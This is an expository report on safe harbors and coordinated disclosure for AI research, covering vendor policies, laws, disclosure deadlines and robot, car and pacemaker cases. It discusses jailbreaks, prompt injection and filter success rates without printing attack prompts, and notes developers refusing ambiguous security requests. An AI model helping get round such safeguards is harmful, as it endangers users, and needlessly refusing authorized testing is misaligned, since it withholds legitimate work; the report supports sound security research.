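Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their access. Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

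The protection would cover research into any behavior that the company's usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and false information as well as security flaws. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and avoid harming users. If they came across other people's data, they would stop and report it. They would also keep any weakness confidential for an agreed period before publishing.

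A promise to keep accounts open is harder to design, because researchers and attackers send similar requests and the company has to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance. Each organization would give its researchers access through its own keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan already had a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics.

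Their alternative would let companies suspend suspicious accounts but give researchers an open appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. Researchers without a university affiliation could also appeal. However, a suspension would still interrupt a researcher's work, perhaps for long enough that the model under study had changed.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that none of the seven developers Longpre and colleagues assessed offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. That suggests the legal promise is fairly easy for a developer to make, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous.

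### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to take legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support a researcher if a third party pursues a claim against her over authorized work. The announcement doesn't list a promise to keep researchers' accounts open, so the text resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal much more than the technical half.

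New HackerOne programs automatically get the platform's older safe harbor for conventional security research, but a company has to choose the AI version. Once it has, only HackerOne can switch the protection off, at the company's request. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers, so a robot maker could display the badge and still list only its website as open to testing.

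AI developers also run programs on their own terms. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a reward program for reports of safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It also commissions tests from a network of outsiders, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. These contracts authorize the testing, but OpenAI chooses both the testers and the work.

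Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, is narrower than HackerOne's text. A tester's sole purpose must be to identify a reportable vulnerability, and she may do only the minimum needed to prove that it exists. That limit makes sense for a database security flaw, which one successful entry can prove. It suits jailbreak research less well, because a single success is little evidence of how often an attack works. The Penn team could compare its main method with crude ones only because it tried each many times.

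### What AI vendors' policies contain

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied how AI companies treat outsiders who report weaknesses. They took 264 companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, partly to exclude businesses that only advertise themselves as using AI. They found disclosure policies for 168 of them. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability.

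Only 48 companies mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units and sorted them by theme, with two people coding a sample independently to check that they agreed. They put the companies in three groups:

- Proactive vendors, 16% of the sample, specify which AI problems they accept and which they don't. They are mostly companies that supply models.
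- Silent vendors, 44%, accept reports but don't discuss AI. Many build applications on top of generative models.
- Restrictive vendors, 39%, either dismiss reports about AI or have no reporting channel. Many sell data science services.

The paper counts 46 companies in the proactive group, which is nearer 17% of 264, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the overall picture.

Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. If those shares apply to all 168 policies, about 54 companies, or roughly one in five of the whole sample, had such a clause.

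Even that figure overstates the protection for attack research. Among policies that addressed AI, only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, while 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A safe harbor usually protects only research within the program's scope, so even a generous one may not protect someone testing the company's safeguards.

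The study examined what companies had published, not how they treat researchers in practice, which may be better or worse than their policies suggest. The figures also predate HackerOne's AI framework and OpenAI's new reward program, so leading model developers may now do better. The silent and restrictive groups are more worrying for robots, because a robot maker that buys its language model resembles the application builders more than it resembles OpenAI.

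### Protection in European law

In 2022 Maltese police arrested three computer science students who had found a flaw in FreeHour, a timetable app popular with students. The three had emailed the company, given it three months to fix the flaw, and asked whether they could have a reward. The police searched them and seized their computers. The government announced pardons in 2025.

The students had mostly followed the customs of security research. But a stranger who describes a flaw, sets a deadline and mentions money can look like a blackmailer to a company that has never received such an email. Maltese law didn't give the students a clear defense, and the company had no published policy they could have followed to avoid the misunderstanding.

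Belgium has put a defense into its statutes. A researcher who looks for vulnerabilities without permission commits no hacking offense if she meets these conditions:

- She has no intention to defraud or cause harm.
- She does only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the vulnerability.
- She promptly reports it to the organization responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority.
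- She doesn't publish it without the Centre's consent.

This defense is stronger than a company's promise because it doesn't depend on the company having made one. In return, the researcher gives up control over publication. If the maker can repair the flaw, she may only have to wait a while. But if she has found a jailbreak that nobody knows how to block, the Centre could have good reasons to withhold consent for years, and she would lose the defense if she published anyway.

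The Belgian law protects research on vulnerabilities. A command that makes a robot strike someone probably counts as one, but bias in a hiring model would be harder to classify that way, much as it is under the American prosecution policy.

The European Union hasn't required other countries to follow Belgium. Recital 75 of the Cyber Resilience Act recognizes that researchers may face criminal and civil liability, and encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them and to exempt them from civil liability. Recitals aren't binding, so a researcher in Malta couldn't enforce this one in court.

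### The new American state laws

Several American states have passed or proposed laws on the most capable AI models, and some security researchers feared that these laws would restrict their work. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io campaigns for legal protection for researchers, so it had good reason to look for threats to them.

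The ten bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which generally include cyberattacks. None of them regulates researchers, creates an offense that researchers could commit, or contains a safe harbor for good-faith research.

Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, though it labels this an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about security, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission to test the system. The laws concern disasters that cause, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an ordinary security test causes nothing close to that harm. But Disclose.io argues that developers restrict any ability that might contribute to such a disaster before one happens.

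The inference is reasonable but hard to test, because developers were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted these bills. The best comparison is Anthropic's stricter filter of June 2026, which followed the federal export controls and suggests that official pressure can have this effect. But those controls were a direct order to one company, and a general duty to write a safety plan is much milder.

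Stricter filters would affect some researchers more than others. Someone who uses a model to check a hospital's network loses time whenever it refuses. Refusals are less of a problem for someone studying the model's own safeguards, because she can record them as results. The greater risk to her is that a system flags her repeated attempts and closes her account.

Connecticut's law partly addresses the problem. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond the access granted, so an authorized test doesn't count as one. Disclose.io points out that this excludes authorized tests from the risks a developer must plan for, but doesn't stop the developer from treating them as misuse.

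### Who decides what good faith is

Good faith depends on both purpose and conduct. HackerOne defines it in nearly the same way as the Justice Department and gives extortion as an example of bad faith. Cases are harder to judge when sincere researchers take risks. A team that tests a robot dog against a dummy in a closed laboratory has clearly tried to avoid harm. If the team runs the same test in a busy corridor for realistic conditions, its purpose is unchanged but its conduct is much harder to defend.

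A company's promise of legal protection does little to protect a researcher if the company can decide afterwards that the researcher acted in bad faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. Longpre and colleagues considered removing such discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and that the two sides should look to best practice if they disagree. But much of the best practice for AI research is unclear. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts at all. A court might have to settle the matter, which would mean the lawsuit that the researcher wanted to avoid.

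### Would a safe harbor shelter attackers?

An attacker could claim to be doing research, and companies might then hesitate to act against him. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbor protects people based on what they do, whatever they call themselves. Somebody who steals data or sells an attack has broken the conditions, and the company can sue him as before. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because the judgment comes afterwards, when there is evidence of what the person did with the weakness. Civil suits were already a weak deterrent to criminals who hide their identity.

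A company deciding whether to suspend an account may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker. Someone who has sent hundreds of requests for weapon instructions may be measuring how often the safeguards fail, or may want the instructions. If the company leaves the account open until it can tell, an attacker may get the instructions first. For the most dangerous subjects, advance vetting by a university is therefore easier to justify than a general promise not to suspend anyone. However, such vetting would make it harder for independent hackers to take part, and some of them are very good at this work.

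Mistakenly leaving an account open does much less damage when the research is on hate speech or bias, so a company could reasonably promise to restore such accounts quickly on appeal. If a robot runs entirely on its own computer, there may be no account to suspend, and refusing a safe harbor would mainly deter people who were willing to give their names.

### Whom a promise binds

A company can waive only its own rights. HackerOne limits its AI framework to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a robot's maker adopted the framework, a researcher could examine the robot's software without fearing legal action from the maker. But if her commands reached a language model on another developer's servers, as with the Penn team's robot dog, she would need that developer's permission too.

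If a researcher's report to the software platform GitHub affects another company, GitHub may share information that doesn't identify her, but only after telling her and getting that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. GitHub shares her name only with her written permission. It can't stop the other company from suing her if the company identifies her by other means.

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. GitHub promises not to pursue criminal action or notify law enforcement over good-faith violations of its policy, but a prosecutor who hears of the research elsewhere can still bring charges. The promise would help in court, because hacking charges usually depend on a lack of authorization, and the company would already have authorized the research. It wouldn't help if the material produced is itself illegal to make. A researcher who tests whether an image generator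 will make sexual images of children could commit a crime if it does, whatever the company had agreed to. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to set clear guidelines for that kind of testing and, where appropriate, to create a safe harbor, which might require legislation.

If a robot's maker and the developer of its AI model both promise not to sue a researcher, those promises don't bind passers-by. If a robot dog knocks someone down during a test in a busy corridor, that person can still sue the researcher and perhaps the university.

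## Coordinated disclosure: telling the maker first

An outside researcher who finds that a spoken command makes a home robot strike people can follow the custom of coordinated disclosure, which is to tell the maker first and publish later. No law in the United States requires her to do this.

She could publish everything immediately, but attackers would learn of the danger along with owners, and the maker would have no repair ready. She could say nothing, which wouldn't help attackers but would leave people living with a robot whose maker doesn't know it is dangerous. Or she could sell the method. Brokers and government agencies buy flaws in widely used software, sometimes for more than a million dollars, but a buyer who plans to use a flaw doesn't want the maker to repair it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publication and silence because it gives the maker a limited period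 of secrecy.

### From report to publication

For software, the procedure normally has six steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker acknowledges the report.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and judges how severe it is.
4. The maker repairs the flaw and releases a patch.
5. The maker or the finder publishes an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have the flaw and what to install. It usually carries a number from CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities.
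6. The finder publishes the technical details.

The security company AISLE sets dates for these steps in its *CNA Disclosure Policy*. It contacts the maker by day 7, expects an acknowledgement by day 14 and publishes on day 90, though it may allow up to 120 days for a complex fix.

Fixing the flaw is often the slowest step. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, and by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. The projects had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. Some reports were probably too recent for a patch. Others may have been false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. But outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms are unlikely to explain why most of the flaws remain unpatched.

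### What the deadline is for

The maker pays for a repair, while much of the harm from a delay falls on its users. Without a deadline, a maker could keep asking the finder to wait. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to repair a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team wanted to encourage faster patching and still leave time for patches to reach users. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025).

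There is reasonable evidence that publishing a flaw speeds up its repair. In a 2010 study of software makers, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. However, the study did not measure the effect of threatening to publish.

The evidence on deadlines themselves is weaker. Makers took about 80 days on average to repair the flaws Project Zero reported in 2018, and 52 days in 2021. The 90-day limit applied throughout, so it can't by itself explain the improvement. There was also no comparison group of makers without a deadline.

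Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines because AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. As an invented example, a 5% chance each month adds up to about 14% over 90 days. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, one month of secrecy is about twice as risky as three months were before. Silvanovich reports that her team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and attackers can use similar tools.

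| Finder | What it looks for | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Flaws in widely used software | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Flaws its models find in others' software | 30 days if high or critical severity, 45 otherwise; 7 if attackers are already using the flaw |
| AISLE | Flaws in software | 90 days, or up to 120 for complex repairs |
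| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | Generally no more than 60 days |

*Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) gives the dates for Project Zero. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's own dates, which apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. A separate policy covers reports that outsiders send to Anthropic about its own products, so a researcher who jailbreaks Fable 5 can't hold the company to the 30 days it gives others.

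Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting longer only creates a false sense of secrecy. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that her team will publish at the deadline whether or not the maker has patched the flaw. Anthropic still intends to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If Silvanovich is right, that wait mainly keeps details from defenders. But she says her picture of attackers is imperfect, and the wait may still hold back the less capable ones.

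A maker with too few staff may be unable to meet a shorter deadline. If a volunteer who maintains a small project can't repair a flaw in 30 days, the flaw may be published unrepaired. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by agreeing on a pace with each project, suggesting patches where it can, and allowing 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and then publish when the deadline expires.

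The finder has to keep to the deadline too. The security company VulnCheck noticed that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the old 90-day limit and were still unpublished nearly three weeks after Anthropic opened its public dashboard.

### Can makers repair AI models?

Coordinated disclosure works for most software because a few conditions usually hold. One identifiable maker is responsible for the code, the flaw is a specific mistake in it, the maker can fix the mistake without damaging the program, and users will receive the fix. AI models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

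An attack on one company's model often works on other companies' models. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded on about two thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are old, but because results can vary this much, a finder has to test each model rather than assume that a weakness is shared by all of them or limited to one.

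Flaws in a language model are harder to pinpoint than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that contain a software flaw, fix them, and rerun the attack to check. A language model's refusals come from training on many examples rather than from particular lines of code, and separate filters may screen the requests and the answers. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a report but leave it vulnerable to reworded ones. Zou and colleagues told the developers about their attack before publishing it. They expected their examples to stop working but saw no clear way to remove the underlying weakness.

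For a model, it makes more sense to think of a repair as lowering the rate at which attacks succeed. Anthropic's June 2026 filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, a large improvement. But if an attack still works once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer of a hosted model can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but nobody can do that for a model running on the attacker's own computer. The rate also applies only to the technique the developer tested, and an attacker can look for a variant.

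Delivering a repair is easier for a hosted model than for most software. The developer changes the model or filter on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. Attackers don't receive a patch they can reverse-engineer, although they can still probe the new version from outside.

Open-weight models are at the other extreme. A developer can release a safer version, and companies that host the model can add filters, but an attacker will keep the old copy even if the developer gets another month to respond. A home robot may fall anywhere between these cases, depending on whether its language model runs on a server or inside the robot and whether its maker answers reports, which Unitree has not always done.

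People also disagree about which behavior needs repair. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 AI vendors. Of the vendor policies that mention AI, 91% accept reports of weaknesses that violate conventional security goals, such as keeping data private. Only 45% accept reports of harmful output, and 17% accept reports of hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. Yet most of the public AI incidents in the study concerned the content that systems produced. If a company regards a behavior as outside its disclosure program, or even as a feature, a private warning may keep the behavior secret without leading to any repair.

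### A center that tells every affected maker

A finder whose attack works on many models has to locate and persuade each maker separately. This can go badly even when the technical flaw is clear. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues reported one weakness to several makers of commercial language models and got little response, and most of the makers released no fix at the time.

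Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for model developers to tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. This would help the developers who took part, but it would do less for an outside researcher or a robot company that buys its model from someone else.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a broader proposal that they and 32 co-authors made in 2025. At the time, researchers who found a flaw either emailed the developer and heard nothing more or posted the flaw on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). Longpre said neither method ensured that the flaw would be fixed.

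Their proposal starts with a standard flaw report. The researcher names the system, records when she tested it, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, she should also measure how often the bad answers appear. A developer can't tell from a screenshot of one alarming reply whether the model gives that reply half the time or once in 10,000 attempts, and the two rates call for different responses.

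Longpre and Appel also want companies to offer flaw bounties (payments for reports) and to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security flaws. Researchers should be able to report anonymously and still correspond with the company while it reproduces and repairs the flaw, which an ordinary company email address doesn't allow.

The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would send it one report, and the center would pass that report to everyone in the supply chain who could act on it, including developers and companies that supply data. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done something similar for software since 1988. AI arguably has a greater need for such a center, because companies often build a model into a product without publicly disclosing whose model it is, so a researcher can't know everyone she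 should warn. In April 2025 the group was building a prototype website for reports and discussing a pilot of the center with possible partners.

The main drawback is that every additional recipient could leak the report. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, telling four makers creates a risk of about 8%, and telling forty creates a risk of about 55%. A store of unrepaired jailbreaks would also attract thieves, a fear security experts raised about the European reporting platform. The center could limit leaks by sending the full method only to those who can repair the model and telling everyone else that an update is coming. But a robot maker might need the method to check its own filters, so the center would face difficult choices about whom to trust.

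### Transluce's policy and the AEF-1 standard

Under the disclosure policy it adopted in August 2026, Transluce generally publishes security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems within 60 days of telling the developer. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If an attack probably works on other models, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

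Transluce sets no such limit for behavioral flaws like flattery. When deciding whether to warn the developer about one, it considers whether the developer is likely to fix it within a reasonable time.

The policy allows several exceptions. If Transluce withholds details because they are too dangerous to publish, it has no deadline for releasing them. It may also keep some of its attack prompts from the developer and use them to test the fix. If the developer has only taught the model to refuse the prompts in the report, the withheld ones will still work.

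Transluce may skip advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers fairly, and many need one. But if Transluce publishes without warning, much of the harm may fall on the developer's users, who aren't responsible for its conduct. The exception is optional, so Transluce can still warn a hostile company when the danger is serious enough.

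Another exception covers tests that Transluce runs with special access under a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement may prevent Transluce from following its own deadline, although it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy. A developer could therefore offer access in exchange for more secrecy than an ordinary finder would allow.

Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for outside organizations that test AI systems. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 requires evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. If so, two evaluators could set very different deadlines and both comply with the standard.

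The standard also does little about the pressures that might lead an evaluator to grant a delay. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they have just left or have a job offer. He also argues that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. His criticism concerns the independence of evaluations, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to agree to delay disclosure by another month.

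A public record of when each report went out would make such delays visible. Anthropic's dashboard has a version of this for software. For each finding, the company publishes a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When it publishes the details later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original. An evaluator of AI models could do the same, and outsiders could then count how many of its findings had passed their deadlines.

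### One jailbreak, four makers

Suppose an evaluator with a policy like Transluce's finds a jailbreak that gets four companies' models to help with serious cyberattacks. Alder, Birch and Cedar run their models on their own servers, while Dogwood releases its model's weights. The evaluator has 200 test prompts and keeps 50 of them to itself.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The evaluator tells all four makers, and sends each the method, 150 prompts and the success rate on its model. |
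| Wednesday 3 February | It tells three companies that host Dogwood's model. |
| Monday 15 February | Alder installs a filter. Successes fall from 120 to 2 on the 150 prompts it received, but only from 40 to 15 on the 50 it never saw. |
| Monday 8 March | Alder's second filter cuts the successes on the withheld prompts to 1. Birch does about as well. Dogwood releases a safer version, and the hosting companies adopt it. |
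| Monday 22 March | Cedar has a filter that blocks too many harmless requests. It shows the evaluator its progress and asks for two more weeks. |
| Friday 2 April | The 60 days end. The evaluator has agreed to Cedar's request, so it announces only that a jailbreak exists and when it will publish more. |
| Friday 16 April | The evaluator names the four models and publishes the success rates before and after the repairs. It withholds the prompts and the method. |

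The evaluator tells all four makers on the same day because a leak from one would expose the others' users. For the same reason, Alder shouldn't describe the method when it finishes its own repair in March. Many software policies let the finder publish as soon as a patch is out, but with a shared weakness, publishing after Alder's patch would leave Cedar's users exposed until Cedar finished its own. Under its policy for software, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support it needs before a flaw that affects many projects at once becomes public.

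Dogwood's model limits how much the evaluator can publish, because thousands of people may still have its old weights, and waiting until 2028 wouldn't remove them. If all four models ran on their makers' servers, the evaluator could reasonably release the method in April, since the filters would stop most attempts. Instead, it publishes enough for customers to know they should update and withholds what an attacker would need. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends this kind of selective disclosure. But other researchers then can't reproduce the result, and the method may stay secret until somebody rediscovers it.

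A company that has built Dogwood's old model into a home robot may not learn of the problem until April, because neither Dogwood nor the evaluator knows who downloaded the weights. If the company had registered with a coordination center, the center could have warned it in February. The company would then have had two months to check whether the jailbreak also worked on spoken commands and, if it sold the robots in the United States, to decide whether it had to report the result to the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

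If Cedar had a history of banning and threatening researchers, the policy would let the evaluator not tell it in February. Cedar would then learn of the jailbreak from the public notice in April, with no filter ready, and attackers would know that its model was worth trying. An anonymous report through a coordinator would be better, because Cedar would still have its 60 days but wouldn't know whom to ban or threaten.

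## Robots, cars and medical devices: what happened when an attack could injure

American regulators dealt with attacks on cars and pacemakers years before anyone jailbroke a robot dog. Their main tool was the recall, in which the maker often repairs the product for free while owners keep it. In both of the best-known cases, the maker had had security test results since early 2014, but the recall began only after outsiders publicized the flaws.

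### The Jeep recall

On 21 July 2015 a magazine described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had remotely taken over a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it. They could affect its steering, throttle and brakes. By then, the researchers had been coordinating with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for nearly nine months, according to *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems.

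Fiat Chrysler had known about the weakness for even longer. In January 2014 outside testers found that the radios in some of its cars would accept commands from strangers because a communications port had been left open by mistake. The company's American arm, FCA US, gave that date in a chronology (FCA US, 2015) it sent to the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The radio's supplier started work on improvements at once, and some newly built cars had them from July 2014. Owners of existing 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015.

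The company contacted NHTSA only after the researchers said they would present the flaw at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Claims Journal (2015). By then 18 months had passed since the test. The rest happened within nine days:

- On 15 July Fiat Chrysler told NHTSA that it planned to write to owners and offer them a software update. It released the update the next day.
- On 20 July NHTSA received the researchers' own report, as NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) records.
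- On 21 July the article appeared, and NHTSA asked for a formal recall.
- By 23 July the mobile network Sprint had blocked the route the researchers had used, and Fiat Chrysler had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

Fiat Chrysler was already offering the repair, so the recall mainly added legal force. The company now had to report its progress every quarter and couldn't sell new cars that lacked the repair. It still said it had not determined the vulnerability to be a safety defect. That wording had a purpose, because a carmaker's deadline for notifying NHTSA normally runs from the day it determines that a safety defect exists. NHTSA disagreed in *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), a letter to the company, and said the statement did not reduce the company's duties.

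Sprint's block protected cars on its network without their owners having to do anything. The software update took much longer because Fiat Chrysler mailed it to owners on USB drives. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38% of those recalled, as dealt with by October 2015. The share reached 68% three months later and almost 99% by July 2017. Cars are easier to trace than most products because their owners have to register them.

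Miller and Valasek presented the details in early August, before Fiat Chrysler had begun sending recall notices to owners. The company objected to "irresponsible disclosure" of how-to information. The timing was less reckless than the number of unpatched cars suggests, because the researchers had first checked that the patch worked and Sprint had already blocked the long-distance attack.

NHTSA then checked whether the repair worked and whether other cars had the same weakness. The agency closed the inquiry with its *ODI Resume* (2016), which concluded that the remedies appeared to have removed the danger. NHTSA had reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article. It confirmed none of them, but a review of complaints can't rule out an attack that nobody noticed. Fiat Chrysler also recalled 7,810 Jeep Renegades. A robot regulator could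 make the same checks when several manufacturers build one company's language model into their products.

It's hard to say how much the publicity contributed to the recall. NHTSA knew of the problem six days before the article appeared and might have demanded a recall anyway. But the company had held a private test report for a year and a half without repairing older cars, so private knowledge alone had not been enough.

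### The St. Jude pacemakers

In 2016 a security firm called MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, instead of the manufacturer. The two firms made the flaws public as part of a plan to profit from a fall in St. Jude's share price, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. Patients learned that their implants might be open to attack when no fix was available.

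St. Jude sued, and its chief executive, Michael Rousseau, said the other side had made false accusations in "a wrongful profit-making scheme" (DOTmed). But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the Department of Homeland Security warned of vulnerabilities in the home transmitter that sends data from patients' implants to their doctors (Mezher (2017), in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, released a software update for the transmitter.

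In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott a formal warning, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.)* (2017). St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated 2 April 2014, but had failed to include its findings in its own risk estimates. Walker, in *FDA Warns on Abbott's St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, quotes the FDA's conclusion that the omission made the risks look acceptable when the assessment had found several of them inadequately controlled. Since St. Jude had made poor use of that private warning, it is doubtful that another in 2016 would have led to a prompt repair, though this doesn't prove everything MedSec and Muddy Waters alleged.

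The correction for the pacemakers came on 29 August 2017, a year after the publication. BioSpace reprinted the FDA's notice in *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017). Despite the recall, patients kept their implants and visited a clinic for new firmware, the software built into the device.

The update itself could fail partway and restore the old firmware, erase the device's settings or stop the device from working. Each of these happened in well under 1% of updates, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But a failure that happened once in 10,000 updates would still affect about 46 of 465,000 patients. Abbott therefore advised that patients who depended on their pacemakers for every heartbeat have the update somewhere with backup equipment. Neither Abbott nor the FDA knew of any attack on the devices, so doctors had to weigh the small,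 measurable risk of updating against a risk of attack that nobody could estimate.

In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to 11 families of implanted defibrillators. RAPS describes the pacemaker action as the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity.

Betting against the maker's shares is a poor way to pay for this kind of research. A short seller earns more if the danger looks severe and no repair is ready, so patients have good reason to want someone else to report the flaws. But the approach did get a regulator's attention, while an assessment that St. Jude itself had commissioned had apparently not led to an adequate response in more than two years.

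### Three disclosures to Unitree

Unitree makes the robot dog that the Pennsylvania researchers jailbroke in 2024. Later researchers have mostly attacked its robots through conventional software flaws, which can give an attacker control without a jailbreak. Researchers often target Unitree's robots because they are cheap and easy to buy.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre first found a hidden remote-access service in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. Makris couldn't say whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or had just programmed the robot sloppily, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called the service a direct threat to national security. A congressional committee then called for an investigation and sanctions, according to OECD's *US Lawmakers Warn of Backdoor Threat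 in Chinese Unitree Robots* (2025).

Researchers have since published three further sets of findings about newer models:

| Published | Finders | Robots affected | Notice to Unitree | State of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 | Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | From 14 May 2025 | Recent updates had not fixed it by 7 October |
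| 26 February 2026 | Makris | Apparently all current models | None | None at publication |
| 27 August 2026 | Olivier Laflamme | G1 EDU humanoid | About two months before the cloud repair | Cloud flaw repaired; no confirmed fix for the robot's own software |

The 2025 flaw let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group that issues catalog numbers for vulnerabilities, states that the flaw exposed every robot of the four models running current firmware, but gives no count of the robots in use.

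Makris and his colleagues wrote to Unitree in May. The company discussed a reward program but took two weeks to create an email address for security reports, according to BeyondMachines (2025). On 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying that month. The researchers published 129 days after their first message, which is longer than Project Zero gives software companies, though Makris had already made one part of the method public in July. The team also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Unitree Go2, but got no answer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

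Unitree responded to the publication on 29 September, announcing that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Eight days later, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw.

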